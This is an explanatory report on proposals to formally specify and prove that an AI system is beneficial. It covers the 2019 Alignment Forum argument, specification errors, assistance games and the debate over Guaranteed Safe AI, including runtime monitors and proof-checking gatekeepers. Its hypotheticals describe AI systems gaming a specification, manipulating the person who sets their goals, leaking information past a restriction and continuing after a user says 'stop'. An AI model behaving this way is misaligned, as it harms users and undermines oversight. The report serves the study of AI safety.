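# Formalising "running this AI system will be beneficial": errors in formal specifications of AI safety, and the alternative of informal design review

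## The claim and the terms needed to follow it

In formal verification, engineers prove mathematically that a model of a system meets a formal specification, which is a statement of what the system must or must not do, written in a language with exact rules of meaning. Chip designers use formal verification to check circuits, and programmers use it to find bugs and security holes. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, have wondered about proving, before anyone switches on a very powerful AI system, that running it will be beneficial. Such a proof would need a formal specification of "beneficial", and no theorem can show that the specification matches what its writer meant.

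A short exchange in *AI Alignment Open Thread August 2019* (2019) contains an argument about what follows from this difficulty. The thread was an experiment on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI safety, and invited researchers to post small questions and very early ideas. One participant wrote that many people seemed to believe humanity needs proof-level guarantees, or something close to them, before it builds powerful AI. The participant added that this belief could mean two different things.

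On the normative reading, it would be irresponsible to build powerful AI without such a guarantee, because extinction would be so bad and AI could plausibly cause it. The empirical reading is a prediction that catastrophe is nearly inevitable if people switch on a powerful AI system without anything close to a proof that running it will do good.

The two claims are easy to confuse. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% might well accept the normative claim, that going ahead is irresponsible, but plainly doesn't accept the empirical claim, that catastrophe is nearly inevitable. In the questioner's conversations, people had agreed with the empirical claim when they first heard it, but further discussion showed that they held only the normative one. The questioner disagreed with the empirical claim. They were unsure about the normative one because powerful AI might reduce other risks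 to human survival.

At least some people in the field at the time held views far from "nearly inevitable". AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* summarises an interview of 6 August 2019 with Shah, then a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. He guessed, extremely roughly and before allowing for other researchers' opinions, that there was a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by optimising against humans. That figure assumed no additional intervention from people then working to protect the long-term future. His estimate is hard to reconcile with the empirical claim unless one also expects the proofs to be found without those people's help.

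The questioner tried to state the best short case for the empirical claim. Powerful AI will change the world, and a neutral result is too implausible to count on, so its effect will be either very good or very bad. Human values are fragile, meaning that an outcome which gets most of them right but drops one or two may still be terrible, so the very bad outcomes are much more likely than the good ones. Only a proof could provide enough evidence to rule out all the bad ones. The questioner would probably have accepted this reasoning for one particular design, a perfect maximiser that pursues whatever utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) its builders give it. For other designs, others in the thread disputed whether anything short of proof could be enough.

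### The reply and its premises

One participant replied after searching LessWrong and Arbital, two sites where such ideas circulated, for people who held the empirical claim. The closest match was a 2012 remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, about stable self-modification, meaning whether an AI system that rewrites itself keeps its original goals. Yudkowsky thought that an AI with a proof of stability might work and that doom was guaranteed for anyone who tried to get by with no proofs at all. In Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, doubted that the problem was especially important. Even *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which favours work on the problem, disclaims absolute safety and aims only to keep each self-modification from adding a significant separate chance of catastrophe.

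Stable self-modification is a narrower property, meaning a claim about one limited aspect of a system, whereas "running this AI system will be beneficial" is a whole-system property, a claim about the total effect of running the system in the world. The participant who replied had not found a serious proposal to formalise and prove a whole-system property of this kind, and gave a reason to doubt that such a proof would settle whether running the system would be beneficial.

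1. To prove that an AI system will be beneficial, someone must first turn "running this AI system will be beneficial" into a formal statement.
2. Writing that statement is itself an informal process, and people make errors in it.
3. The only way to gain confidence in the statement is for many competent researchers to try to find flaws in it and fail.
4. Those researchers could instead look for flaws in the AI design directly, reasoning informally, while also proving or testing narrower properties that bear on safety.
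5. Given enough resources, this might produce a similar level of confidence. So a proof of benefit may not be the only route to it.

The first step is implicit in the reply, and the others are more or less explicit. The fifth is the conclusion, which is qualified with "perhaps" in the original. Even so, it was enough for the participant to say that the empirical claim didn't seem to make sense as written, since that claim treats proof as the only safeguard against catastrophe for humanity.

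A little arithmetic shows where the force of this comes from. Let *c* be the reviewers' confidence that the formal statement captures what they meant by "beneficial". Suppose that everything after that goes perfectly: the proof has no gaps and the running system behaves exactly as its model does. The confidence that the system will be beneficial is then

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *b*,

where *b* is the chance that the system turns out to be beneficial even though the statement was wrong. If *c* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.5, the result is 0.95. If *b* is zero, the result is 0.9. A flawless proof has removed all doubt about whether the system meets the statement, and it has done nothing at all to raise *c*, which came entirely from people reading the statement and trying to break it.

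Let *d* be the confidence that the same people could reach by examining the design itself. The empirical claim requires *d* to be tiny. But *c* and *d* come from the same kind of work by the same kind of people, so anyone who expects *c* to be high and *d* to be tiny would need to explain the difference. One possible explanation, which premises 1 to 4 don't rule out, is that reviewing a definition is much easier than reviewing an AI system.

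The reply leaves open the possibility that informal review is too weak to check either a formal statement of benefit or the design itself. A proof of benefit would then rest on a statement that nobody should trust, and direct review of the design would be no better. The two routes would still be equally reliable, but neither would give enough confidence for a technology with these stakes. The argument compares the routes without estimating how safe either one is, so someone could agree with every premise and remain very worried.

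The word "only" in premise 3 looks to me like the most exposed part in ordinary logic, so it deserves care.

People can also learn about a formal statement by deriving consequences from it and seeing whether any are absurd, or by writing two versions independently and checking whether they agree. But a person still has to judge whether a consequence is absurd, and two versions can share a mistake, so these methods look more like ways to organise the search for flaws than substitutes for it.

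According to the reply, an advantage of proof is that the part that might be flawed is much smaller, since reviewers need to get the formal statement right rather than the whole AI design. But proof might be very burdensome, because it would take a great deal of research and limit designers to systems they can prove things about, which could make those systems less competitive than others. The participant thought it too early to draw a strong conclusion about which approach was more advisable.

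### A specification for sorting

A much simpler task shows how a formal statement can go wrong. Suppose a programmer wants a program that takes a list of numbers and returns them from smallest to largest. Everybody knows what the result should look like, so the programmer only has to write that requirement down exactly.

A natural first attempt is "the output is in order". Formally, if position *i* comes before position *j* in the output, the number at *i* is no greater than the number at *j*. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because an empty list has no two positions to compare.

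The programmer notices and adds "of the same length as the input". A program given the list 3, 1, 2 can still return 0, 0, 0, which is in order and has three numbers.

The specification should have required the output to be a reordering of the input, meaning that each number appears exactly as many times in the output as in the input. This requirement excludes both cheats, except on the few inputs where they happen to give the right answer. It also makes the length condition redundant, since a reordering always has the same length as the original.

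Proof did not expose the flaws in the two bad versions of the specification. A verifier, the software that checks whether a program meets its specification, would have correctly approved the empty-list program under the first version. The programmer found each flaw by thinking of a program that met the specification but obviously didn't sort. This illustrates premise 3 on a very small scale, where flaws are much easier to find because anyone can recognise an unsorted list on sight.

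Even the third version is complete only if it covers everything the programmer wants. If the program sorts employee records by salary, two people on the same salary can come out in either order, but an accountant may need them to stay in their original order. The requirement also sets no time limit. A program that tries every possible ordering until it finds the right one would meet it, although a list of just 20 different numbers has about 2.4 billion billion orderings.

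None of these errors does much harm while a competent programmer is honestly trying to sort. They matter when something selects programs purely for meeting the specification. An automated search for the shortest program that meets the first version would probably return one that outputs the empty list. A participant in *AI Alignment Open Thread August 2019* described the equivalent for AI, in which scientists train a network to recognise smiling faces, then give a very powerful optimiser the goal of producing what the network recognises. In the laboratory the optimiser makes the scientists smile, but once it can, it fills the universe with cameras pointed at pictures of smiles.

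### What a proof covers

To verify a system, engineers need three descriptions. The first is a model of the system, which for sorting is the program's text and exact rules for what each instruction does. The second is a model of the environment, which covers the lists that may arrive and what else might happen while the program runs. The third is the property to prove, here that the output is in order and is a reordering of the input. A verifier then looks for a proof that the system has the property in that environment. If the property fails, the verifier can often produce a counterexample, a specific case in which it fails.

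A proof is attractive because it covers every case the models allow, without checking them one at a time, while a test covers only one. For example, a simple sorting method picks up numbers one by one and inserts each into its place among those already picked up. A single number is trivially in order. If the numbers picked up so far are in order, inserting the next one in the right place keeps them in order, without losing a number or introducing an extra one. Both properties therefore hold after every step, including the last, for a list of any length. Another participant in the thread used sorting to make this point, arguing that the insight behind a good algorithm is often the same insight that the proof needs.

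The formal description of the environment in which an AI system acts is usually called a world model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) sets out the Guaranteed Safe AI research programme, which builds its guarantees from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The resulting proof holds relative to the world model.

That is a large qualification. For example, a self-driving car might be required never to hit anything. If the world model lets other drivers do anything physically possible, no car can meet the requirement, because somebody can always swerve into it. If the engineers assume that other drivers obey the law, a proof may be possible, but it won't cover a driver who runs a red light. The engineers have to use their judgement about the world to choose assumptions somewhere in between.

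### Where error can enter

*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk on the website of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, separates the properties that should hold, the specification of what a system does, the implementation, and reality, with a substantial difficulty in each gap between them. (The talk uses "specification" for something closer to what this report calls a model of the system.) It helps to distinguish four places where an error can enter a proof that an AI system is beneficial.

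The first is the property, whose formal statement may differ from what its writers meant, as "in order" differs from "sorted". This mismatch is called a specification error.

The second is the world model, which may leave out something that matters. The sorting proof assumes that the program can compare any two numbers in the list. Many programming languages have a special value, "not a number", for the result of a meaningless calculation, and testing whether it is smaller or larger than anything else always returns false. If the list contains this value, the proof no longer applies.

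The third place an error can occur is the proof itself, because a long argument written by hand can contain a gap that its readers miss. Software can check each step, and readers then only have to trust that software.

Finally, the running system may not match its mathematical model. A proof might treat whole numbers as unlimited in size, while the computer stores them in 32 bits, so that adding two large positive numbers can give a negative one. One participant in the thread, who was fairly hopeful about proofs, asked how precisely the model of an AI corresponds to the code and hardware. That participant's ideal was to verify a theorem about the exact code that people will run, with looser kinds of correspondence as a fallback.

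More mathematics helps with some of these errors much more than with others. Proof-checking software deals well with gaps in a proof. Engineers can reduce the mismatch between the model and the machine by also verifying the lower layers, down to the design of the chip, though the lowest layer still relies on physical measurements. They can test a world model against observation, at least for situations that have already occurred.

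The property is harder to check. The people specifying it could write a second, more general formal statement of what they want and prove that the first implies it. This would be useful because it could reveal a contradiction between the two. But they would then need a reason to believe that the second statement means what they intended, and a third statement would raise the same question. For sorting, the question is soon settled because people can look at a list and agree on whether it is sorted, but there is no such easy check for "beneficial".

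## What a formal statement of benefit must settle, and who has tried to write one

Two people could watch the same AI system for years, agree on everything it had done and still disagree on whether it had been beneficial, because the word leaves so much open. A formal statement has to settle all of it. One simple form would be

*P* [ *A*(*u*₁, …, *u*ₙ) > *A*(*b*₁, …, *b*ₙ) ] ≥ *p*.

Here *u*₁ is the first person's welfare over some period if people run the system, and *b*₁ is that person's welfare over the same period if people don't run it. *A* is a rule that combines everybody's welfare into one number. The probability *P* comes from a world model, and *p* is the minimum probability required. In words, the system is beneficial if people as a whole will very probably be better off with it than without it.

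Whoever writes the formula has to decide who is on its list of people. The list might include everyone alive today, only the developer's customers, or future generations, and perhaps animals. Future generations are a problem for the formula because a powerful AI system will affect who is born, so person 40 in the world with the system may not exist in the world without it.

The baseline for comparison is also undecided. "Without the system" could mean no AI at all, a competitor's system that arrives six months later, or the best system the same team could have built. Welfare might mean income, health, reported satisfaction or getting what one wants, and a persuasive system could raise reported satisfaction just by talking to people. *A* might add up everyone's welfare or count only the welfare of the worst-off person. The choice of period matters because a system could help people for ten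 years and leave them helpless afterwards. Someone has to choose *p*, or drop it and use the average outcome instead. Since all the probabilities come from the world model, someone also has to decide whose world model to use.

### Two people and one system

Suppose the world contains two people, each with a welfare of 10. An AI system has a 99% chance of raising one person's welfare to 30 and lowering the other's to 9, and a 1% chance of failing and reducing both to 0. The expected total welfare, the average over the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is 0.99 × 39 + 0.01 × 0 = 38.61 with the system and 20 without it.

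| Definition of "beneficial" | Without the system | With the system | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total welfare rises | 20 | 38.61 | Passes |
| Expected welfare of the worse-off person rises | 10 | 8.91 | Fails |
| Nobody loses | Both at 10 | The second person gets 9 or 0 | Fails |
| The chance of catastrophe is below 0.1% | 0% | 1% | Fails |

Each of these definitions could be exactly what somebody means. The error would be to write down a definition other than the intended one, or to write one down without noticing its consequences.

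Under the first definition, the system counts as beneficial if its chance of failure is below 19/39, or about 49%. Many people who would endorse a requirement that expected total welfare must rise would be horrified to learn that they had accepted almost even odds of losing everything. They would probably find out only by putting numbers in.

A change that looks purely technical can reverse the verdict. Suppose the writers multiply the two welfares instead of adding them, which favours equal shares. The product is 100 without the system and 270 if the system works, so the expected product is 267.3 and the system passes. Now suppose they replace the product with its logarithm, perhaps to keep the numbers small. A logarithm never changes which of two numbers is larger, so both rules rank outcomes the same way when there is no uncertainty. But the product is zero if the system fails, and the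 logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so any chance of failure, however small, outweighs every possible gain and the system does not pass.

The choice of comparison and the choice of time period have similar effects. If an illness would otherwise bring both people down to 5, both gain when the system works, and "nobody loses" is 99% likely to hold. If a rival design would certainly bring both to 25, expected total welfare is 11.39 lower with this system. If the 1% risk recurs every year and failure is permanent, the chance of failure within 50 years is about 39%, and the expected total for the year is below 20 from year 67 onwards.

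### Benefit and its neighbours

Correctness, safety and harmlessness sound like benefit but are easier to state. A program is correct if it does what its specification requires, so a sorting program is still correct when a blackmailer uses it to rank victims by income. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* calls a system safe if its effects stay within limits that people have declared acceptable, so an unplugged computer is safe even though it benefits no one. A system is harmless if it makes nobody worse off, although exact definitions of "worse off" have counterexamples.

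Proving any of these would not prove benefit, and benefit doesn't imply them either. For example, the system above is beneficial by the first definition in the table, but it makes one of two people worse off and carries a risk that few regulators would accept.

### Defining "good" by what someone would conclude

One way to avoid making all these choices in advance is to define the good as whatever a suitable person would conclude after thinking for long enough. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this indirect normativity. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity*, an entry on a discussion site for effective altruists, describes it as specifying an AI's values by reference to, say, what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* puts the idea into one line:

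*U*(*w*) = how good I would judge the world *w* to be, after an idealised process of reflection.

A powerful AI would then choose the action with the highest expected *U*.

The right-hand side is still in English. Christiano (2012) tried to express it mathematically in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a post on a personal blog, describes the proposal as starting with a mathematical model of a single human brain and an exact specification of an environment for that brain. In this environment, the person has enormous computing power and as long as they like to think, and what they produce at the end determines the AI's goal. The AI only has to reason about what the result would be, without anyone running the process, so even an AI with weak hardware could start from a rough guess and improve on it.

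Christiano did not think his 2012 specification adequately solved the problem of controlling AI. But to his knowledge, it was the first precise specification of a goal that was "not terrible", meaning that it would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without any restrictions. This is a much weaker standard than "beneficial".

The proposal leaves the hard choices to the imagined person, but the person's designers still have to choose whose brain to model, which largely answers the question "for whom". They also have to be sure that this person is wise enough for the job and will stay sane over what might be centuries of solitary thought. The blog post objects that the proposal assumes consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter morally, and suggests that people may choose this view because it is the easiest to teach to a computer.

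The AI outside the imagined process creates other difficulties. It might consume everything within reach to compute exactly what the person would conclude. If the imagined person thinks about what the AI will do, the AI may also have a reason to act in ways that lead the person to choose an easily satisfied goal. One safeguard would be to give the imagined process no input and have the person ignore the AI completely. But someone setting an AI's goal will at some point want to think about how the AI would respond to it.

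Even a perfect *U* doesn't settle what "expected *U* if the AI does *a*" means. Arbital points out that someone must also say how to work out what would happen if the AI did *a*, and its essay proposes leaving that question to the AI as well.

The most awkward feature of this proposal for the 2019 thread's argument is that nobody can inspect *U*. The sorting programmer could look at an output and see that it was wrong. Reviewers of this proposal can read the description of the brain and its surroundings, but they can't compute what the person would decide about even one world and check whether it looks absurd. If they searched for years and found no flaw, that would be weaker evidence that the specification is correct than if they could see its consequences.

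### Assistance games and "provably beneficial" AI

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, popularised the phrase "provably beneficial". In *Human Compatible* (2019) he proposed three principles: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain about what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

The formal version is an assistance game, also called Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning. A human and an AI act in a shared world, and each new state depends only on the previous state and their actions. Both receive the same reward, *R*(*s*, *a*, *a*′; *θ*), where *s* is the state, *a* and *a*′ are their actions, and *θ* describes what the human wants. The human knows *θ*, but the AI has only a probability for each possible *θ*, which it updates as it watches the human act.

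The human and the AI want the same thing, but only the human knows what it is, so they do best by communicating. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Russell co-authored, the best strategies include active teaching and active learning, and the hope is that an AI designed this way will accept correction instead of dogmatically pursuing a fixed goal. The paper suggests that engineers could verify specifications inside such a game, and that a natural specification would be that the AI is provably beneficial to the human.

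Russell sketched the kind of theorem he would eventually like: if a machine has certain components, connected and trained in certain ways, then with very high probability its behaviour will be very close in value, for humans, to the best behaviour possible on any machine with the same computational and physical capabilities.

This answers several of the questions that "beneficial" leaves open. The measure is human preferences, and the comparison is with the best such a machine could do, which is a far more demanding standard than having no machine. "Very high" and "very close" still need numbers. "For humans" needs a rule for combining different people's preferences, because the basic game has only one human. In the two-person example, one person would want the system and the other would not, and the AI could not learn how much weight to give each by watching them, however long it watched.

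The largest gap is in how to infer what people want from what they do. Someone who always takes the stairs may enjoy the exercise, be afraid of lifts or not know that the building has one. More observations of them taking the stairs won't show which explanation is right. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* acknowledges that most sources of data cannot identify a person's reward function uniquely, even with unlimited data, and that many methods for learning it are highly sensitive to their assumptions about the data. It adds that many of these problems also affect assistance games.

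A short calculation shows what a wrong assumption can do. An AI is about to do something that it thinks is 90% likely to help its user, and the possible gain and the possible loss are equally large. The user says "stop". The AI's model of people assumes that they object to 90% of harmful actions but also, by mistake, to 40% of helpful ones. The chance that the action would help, given the objection, is then

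(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.8,

so the AI does best, by its own model, to carry on. Suppose that this user really objects to only 1% of helpful actions. The correct figure is then about 9%, and the AI should have stopped.

A proof that the AI acts as well as possible for the user, given its model of the user, would be valid throughout. The AI's uncertainty about the user's wishes doesn't help, because it misinterprets the evidence about them. The designers could let the AI learn the 40% figure too, but that would require further assumptions, which could also be wrong.

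### Guaranteed Safe AI and the retreat from "beneficial"

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, whose lead authors are David Dalrymple and Joar Skalse, avoids most of these questions by requiring less. Its guarantee can be a proof that the system never breaks the safety specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it does. The specification should express the risks that a society is willing to accept, ideally decided collectively.

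The paper grades safety specifications from 0 to 7 by how much safety each kind would provide if it succeeded. The table paraphrases these levels and adds a last column showing where a specification error seems most likely to arise.

| Level | Kind of specification | Likely source of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nobody has said what counts as safe |
| 1 | A pool of human judges | The judges |
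| 2 | Ordinary language that an opaque AI system interprets | The AI's reading of the words |
| 3 | Hand-written formal statements of limited properties | Whatever the writers left out |
| 4 | Logic whose basic concepts are learned by neural networks | The learned concepts |
| 5 | Parts that AI writes and people check | Parts that look right alone but combine badly |
| 6 | Hand-written formal statements of comprehensive properties | Omissions in a much longer text |
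| 7 | Everything humans might want, in all contexts | None, if anyone could write it |

Only level 7 comes close to "beneficial". The words "if it succeeded" matter because a flawed statement at level 6 could easily be worse than a sound one at level 3.

The paper also excludes goals that require an unbounded evaluation of the world, such as "make total welfare as high as possible", because it must be possible to satisfy a safety specification completely. Once an AI has brought the chance of catastrophe below 0.1%, it has finished and, unlike an AI told to maximise welfare, has no reason to look for ever stranger ways of doing better. This seems a sensible precaution, but it means the programme deliberately gives up on most of what people would mean by benefit and aims to limit harm instead.

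Even those limits can be hard to formalise. One example in the paper is the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who receives it, so the world model would have to be very detailed. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then someone would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. Engineers could also use something measurable that normally accompanies harm, but an AI that optimises hard may find cases where one occurs without the other.

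The paper's specification for translating a program from one language to another requires the new program to be equivalent to the old one and free of certain kinds of security hole. Engineers can make these requirements exact. Other examples use broader terms. The specification for a household robot includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", and the one for an AI that proposes ways to stabilise the climate includes the health of the ecosystem. These are English descriptions of what a formal specification would have to cover, and writing that specification would be most of the work.

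World models have grades too, from 0, where all assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data, to 5, where a specification has to hold in every possible world and so needs no model. The grades in between include opaque simulators, models fully audited by experts, and models formally derived from the laws of physics. The paper also gives a formula for how errors in the model weaken a guarantee. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most *ε* at each step, then a property proved for *n* steps will hold in reality with a probability of at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. With an error probability of 1 in 1,000 per step, the guaranteed probability over 1,000 steps is only about 37%.

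The paper responds to the objection that all this is too difficult by arguing that most approaches to AI safety need a formal specification, or at least a formal account of what the AI should optimise, so the difficulty is not unique to this one. That defence is fair when the alternative is training an AI to maximise a score. It is much weaker when the alternative is informal design review, whose appeal is that reviewers can recognise a flaw without first defining what a flaw is.

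A related defence is that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model merely makes them explicit. This is true, but strategies differ greatly in how much they assume. Doctors were reasonably confident that aspirin was safe for most patients decades before anyone knew how it worked. They assumed that future patients would resemble past ones, which is much less than a model of the human body has to assume. The paper's answer would be that powerful AI will itself create situations unlike any in the past, and the comparison with aspirin is weaker in those situations.

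### The dispute over the programme

Critics have focused on the world model and the specification rather than the proofs. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, likes formal verification and maintains a popular tool for testing whether programs have the properties their authors want. He objects that the programme moves the problem without solving it, because someone still has to convince him that the world model matches the world. He would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem. This is close to the fourth premise of the argument in the 2019 thread.

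Another critic, Andrew Dickson, used the example of the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers had a formal guarantee that its onboard software would run without certain internal faults. They had no proof about the physical landing, or even that a short circuit wouldn't stop the computer. Nora Ammann, one of the paper's co-authors, quotes this passage and answers it at length in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

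Ammann agrees that the guarantees concern a model and that no model is perfect, but replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model that specifies only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without anyone knowing the temperature. The proof needs a sound overapproximation, which is a model that allows everything the real world might do and possibly some things it won't. Anything engineers prove about all the behaviour in such a model also holds for the real behaviour. A monitor can also check the running system and hand control to a simpler backup if the observations no longer fit the model.

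Soundness alone is easy to achieve, however. In the self-driving car example, the model that let other drivers do anything was sound but useless. In the discussion below Ammann's post, a critic who had declined to co-author the original paper said it was not feasible to produce sound models that also rule out enough to be useful, together with specifications of non-trivial safety properties. He called the claim that it was feasible "risible". He thought runtime monitoring was an excellent idea, but asked why anyone with a real guarantee would need it.

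That last objection seems hasty, because a guarantee relative to a model is worth having even when the model might be wrong, and a monitor is a reasonable way to detect errors in it. One participant who works on the programme also accepted that the model might be wrong, but concluded that "guaranteed" is a misnomer for an approach that offers one imperfect layer of protection among several. This participant thought the guarantees about each component confine the remaining error to the gap between the model and the world and the gap between the specification and the intention behind it. That is a real gain, although a mistake in a definition of benefit would fall in the second gap.

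Ammann concedes more about specifications than the original paper does. She says the programme often needs to specify only which states of a particular system are acceptable, rather than human preferences as a whole. Sometimes it doesn't need even that. In one design, engineers pair a powerful, untrusted controller with a simple, trusted one, and verify only that for the next couple of steps the system stays in a state from which the simple controller can return it to safety. Agustín Martinez Suñe, replying to Dickson, added that a specification can include probabilities of harm, so nobody has to promise a failure rate of zero.

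*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* also describes the approach's limits. The approach works best in fields that scientists understand well and that aren't chaotic, such as electrical grids and supply chains. It doesn't suit problems that depend on what particular individuals do, and Ammann does not consider it promising for chatbots, because language is too open a domain.

The critic who had turned down co-authorship found this frustrating. He said that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when they discuss whether the approach is feasible, and about the urgent need for guarantees on current or near-future AI when they discuss why it matters. He allowed that these were often different advocates. His complaint still seems the most damaging in the exchange, at least for anyone who hopes to prove that a general AI system is beneficial, because such a system talks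 to people and acts among them, and Ammann expects the least in those cases.

Another participant in the discussion asked how anyone would write a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Ammann's post contains part of an answer. If an AI must prove both that its solution is correct and that no other solution is, it can only give that solution or decline to answer, so it can send its users at most one bit of information of its own choosing. A reader developed this into a model of people that assumes manipulating them takes at least *N* bits. The reader also noted that no one knows a good value for *N*, and that an AI could leak more information through the time it takes to answer. Even if the restriction worked, the system could do only tasks with a single provably correct answer.

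Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the paper, gave a different defence of the programme. He argues that a complex system without a proof of its safety properties is very likely to be unsafe, because powerful AI systems will probably find and exploit every weakness. He thinks critics get this backwards and take it to mean that proof makes safety easy. For systems like today's large neural networks, he proposes putting a gatekeeper between the network and the world rather than proving properties of the network itself. The network would have to supply a proof that each proposed action meets the specification, and the gatekeeper would only check the proof, which takes little computation.

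This is fairly close to the empirical claim that the participant in the 2019 thread had looked for and hardly found. However, it concerns safety properties, mainly those that an intelligent attacker would try to break. A single overlooked hole in a bank's software may be enough to defeat its security if an attacker never stops searching. The claim less obviously applies to benefit, where much of the uncertainty is about what people want.

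Gödel's completeness theorem states that whatever is true in every structure satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Proponents have sometimes claimed that, by this theorem, any safety property that really holds of a system has a formal proof, but the theorem is weaker than that. Someone still has to supply axioms that describe the system and its surroundings, and a property that holds in the real world may have no proof if it fails in another structure that satisfies those axioms.

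The research agenda had few results when Ammann replied to the critics, less than a year after the paper appeared. Safeguarded AI, a funding programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), was paying researchers to develop a modelling language that could express several kinds of uncertainty. One critic called the whole agenda "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration project. A defender agreed that there were no compelling demonstrations yet, but thought the charge was unfair so early on and expected the projects that ARIA and others were funding to serve as tests.

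### How much detail is enough

In March 2024 the cargo ship *Dali* lost power and struck the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, which collapsed. The case came up in the argument over provable safety because the property one would want to prove is simple: the ship will not lose power for long enough to hit something.

Engineers have no hope of completing the proof if they model the ship at the level of basic physics. Modelling it as a circuit diagram makes the proof trivial, because a power source on a circuit diagram never fails. The useful models are somewhere in between, and the mathematics doesn't determine where.

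Suppose engineers give each of two generators a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a voyage. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million. But if both generators burn fuel from the same tank, contaminated fuel could stop them together, and the true chance could be close to 1 in 1,000. The engineers can add the tank to the model. They may then think of the switchboard that both generators feed, a crew member who skips an inspection, or a manager who puts off a repair. At every stage they can prove something about the threats they have listed, but the proof doesn't show whether they have missed any.

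Proponents replied that they want to put reliable limits on the probability of physical failures, which they don't expect to prevent entirely. They also want to design ships that do less damage when they fail, and to keep records of manufacture and maintenance that nobody can forge. They asked why the ship had no anchor that drops automatically and why no tugs were guiding it. These are good questions, and any experienced harbour pilot could have asked them without a formal model. A sceptic added that a safe design is only the first of many steps, since managers can remove features, shipyards can do poor work and crews can ignore the manual.

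Formal records might well help with some of those later steps. But the list of threats has to come from people who know ships and try to imagine how one could go wrong, so the formal approach still includes an informal design review. The formalism adds a check that the design handles everything on the list.

### Whether anyone could ever write it down

Every proposal so far assumes an answer to whether safety, let alone benefit, can be specified at all. There are three broad possible answers.

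It may be possible to specify safety formally, and if so, someone will eventually write a definition that software can use. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* depends on this being possible for particular systems in particular settings, which looks reasonable. Russell's three principles depend on it being possible for AI in general, but they are still far from mathematically precise.

Benefit may instead be only informally specifiable. People would then understand what they want well enough to write it down, in philosophy or even in mathematics, but no practical tool could check a system against it. Christiano's definition of *U* seems to belong here, since it is meant to be exact but nobody could compute it. Nobody could then prove that a system would be beneficial, but reviewers would have a written standard to compare its design against.

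Or safety may be impossible to specify. People might recognise many bad outcomes and still fail to write a statement that covers all of them. This looks more likely to those who expect the damage to come from the combined effect of many ordinary AI systems, none of which does anything a specification would forbid. Informal review would then also lack a complete standard, and reviewers would have to judge each design by the failures they could imagine.

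## Definitions of harm, side effects and shutdown, and the counterexamples to them

Premise 2 of the argument in the 2019 thread is that people make errors when they turn an informal idea into a formal statement. Harm, side effects and obedience to an off switch are better tests of this premise than "beneficial", which hardly anyone has finished defining. All three are small parts of what people mean by benefit, and researchers have written exact definitions of each and then criticised them.

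### Harm

In everyday terms, an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this idea into a formula. Slightly simplified, it is

*h* = Σ *P*(*y*′ | *a*, *y*) × max{0, *U*(*y*′) − *U*(*y*)}.

Here *a* is the agent's action, *y* is the outcome, and *U* is the utility of the person affected. The sum covers every outcome *y*′ that might have followed if the agent had taken a default action instead, each weighted by its probability given what actually happened. The harm is how much better off the person would have been on average under the default, counting only the cases in which they would have been better off.

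Their first example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive, so a system that compares only survival rates can't distinguish the treatments. But half of the patients killed by the second treatment would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0.1, while the first treatment's is zero.

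Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. If the default is that Alice doesn't steal, Bob would have lost the clubs to Eve anyway, so *h* is zero even though Alice plainly harmed him. Philosophers call this pre-emption, because one cause acts before another that would have done the same damage.

Richens and colleagues repaired the definition by letting its user count only the effects along chosen causal paths. If the user ignores Alice's effect on Eve, Eve still doesn't steal in the imagined world, so Bob keeps his clubs and the harm is their full value.

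The causal model doesn't determine which paths to count, so someone has to choose them. The same paper shows this with two stories. In one, a thief takes one of Bob's two dollars, which prevents a better thief from taking both. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't reach them, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. Intuitively, the first thief harmed Bob and Alice didn't, but the two stories have identical equations. Both actions are harmful if only direct effects count, and neither is harmful if all effects count. The paper concludes that whether Alice harmed Bob is ambiguous until someone specifies which effects matter.

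Failing to help causes a different problem. If Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs, he is worse off than if she had given them, but she hasn't harmed him. Comparing her choice with a default action gives the right result, because Alice doesn't give away clubs by default. If she works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the default is to hand them over, so withholding them counts as harm. These results are sensible, but they depend on a prior judgement about what Alice owes Bob, which many people would have expected a definition of harm to supply.

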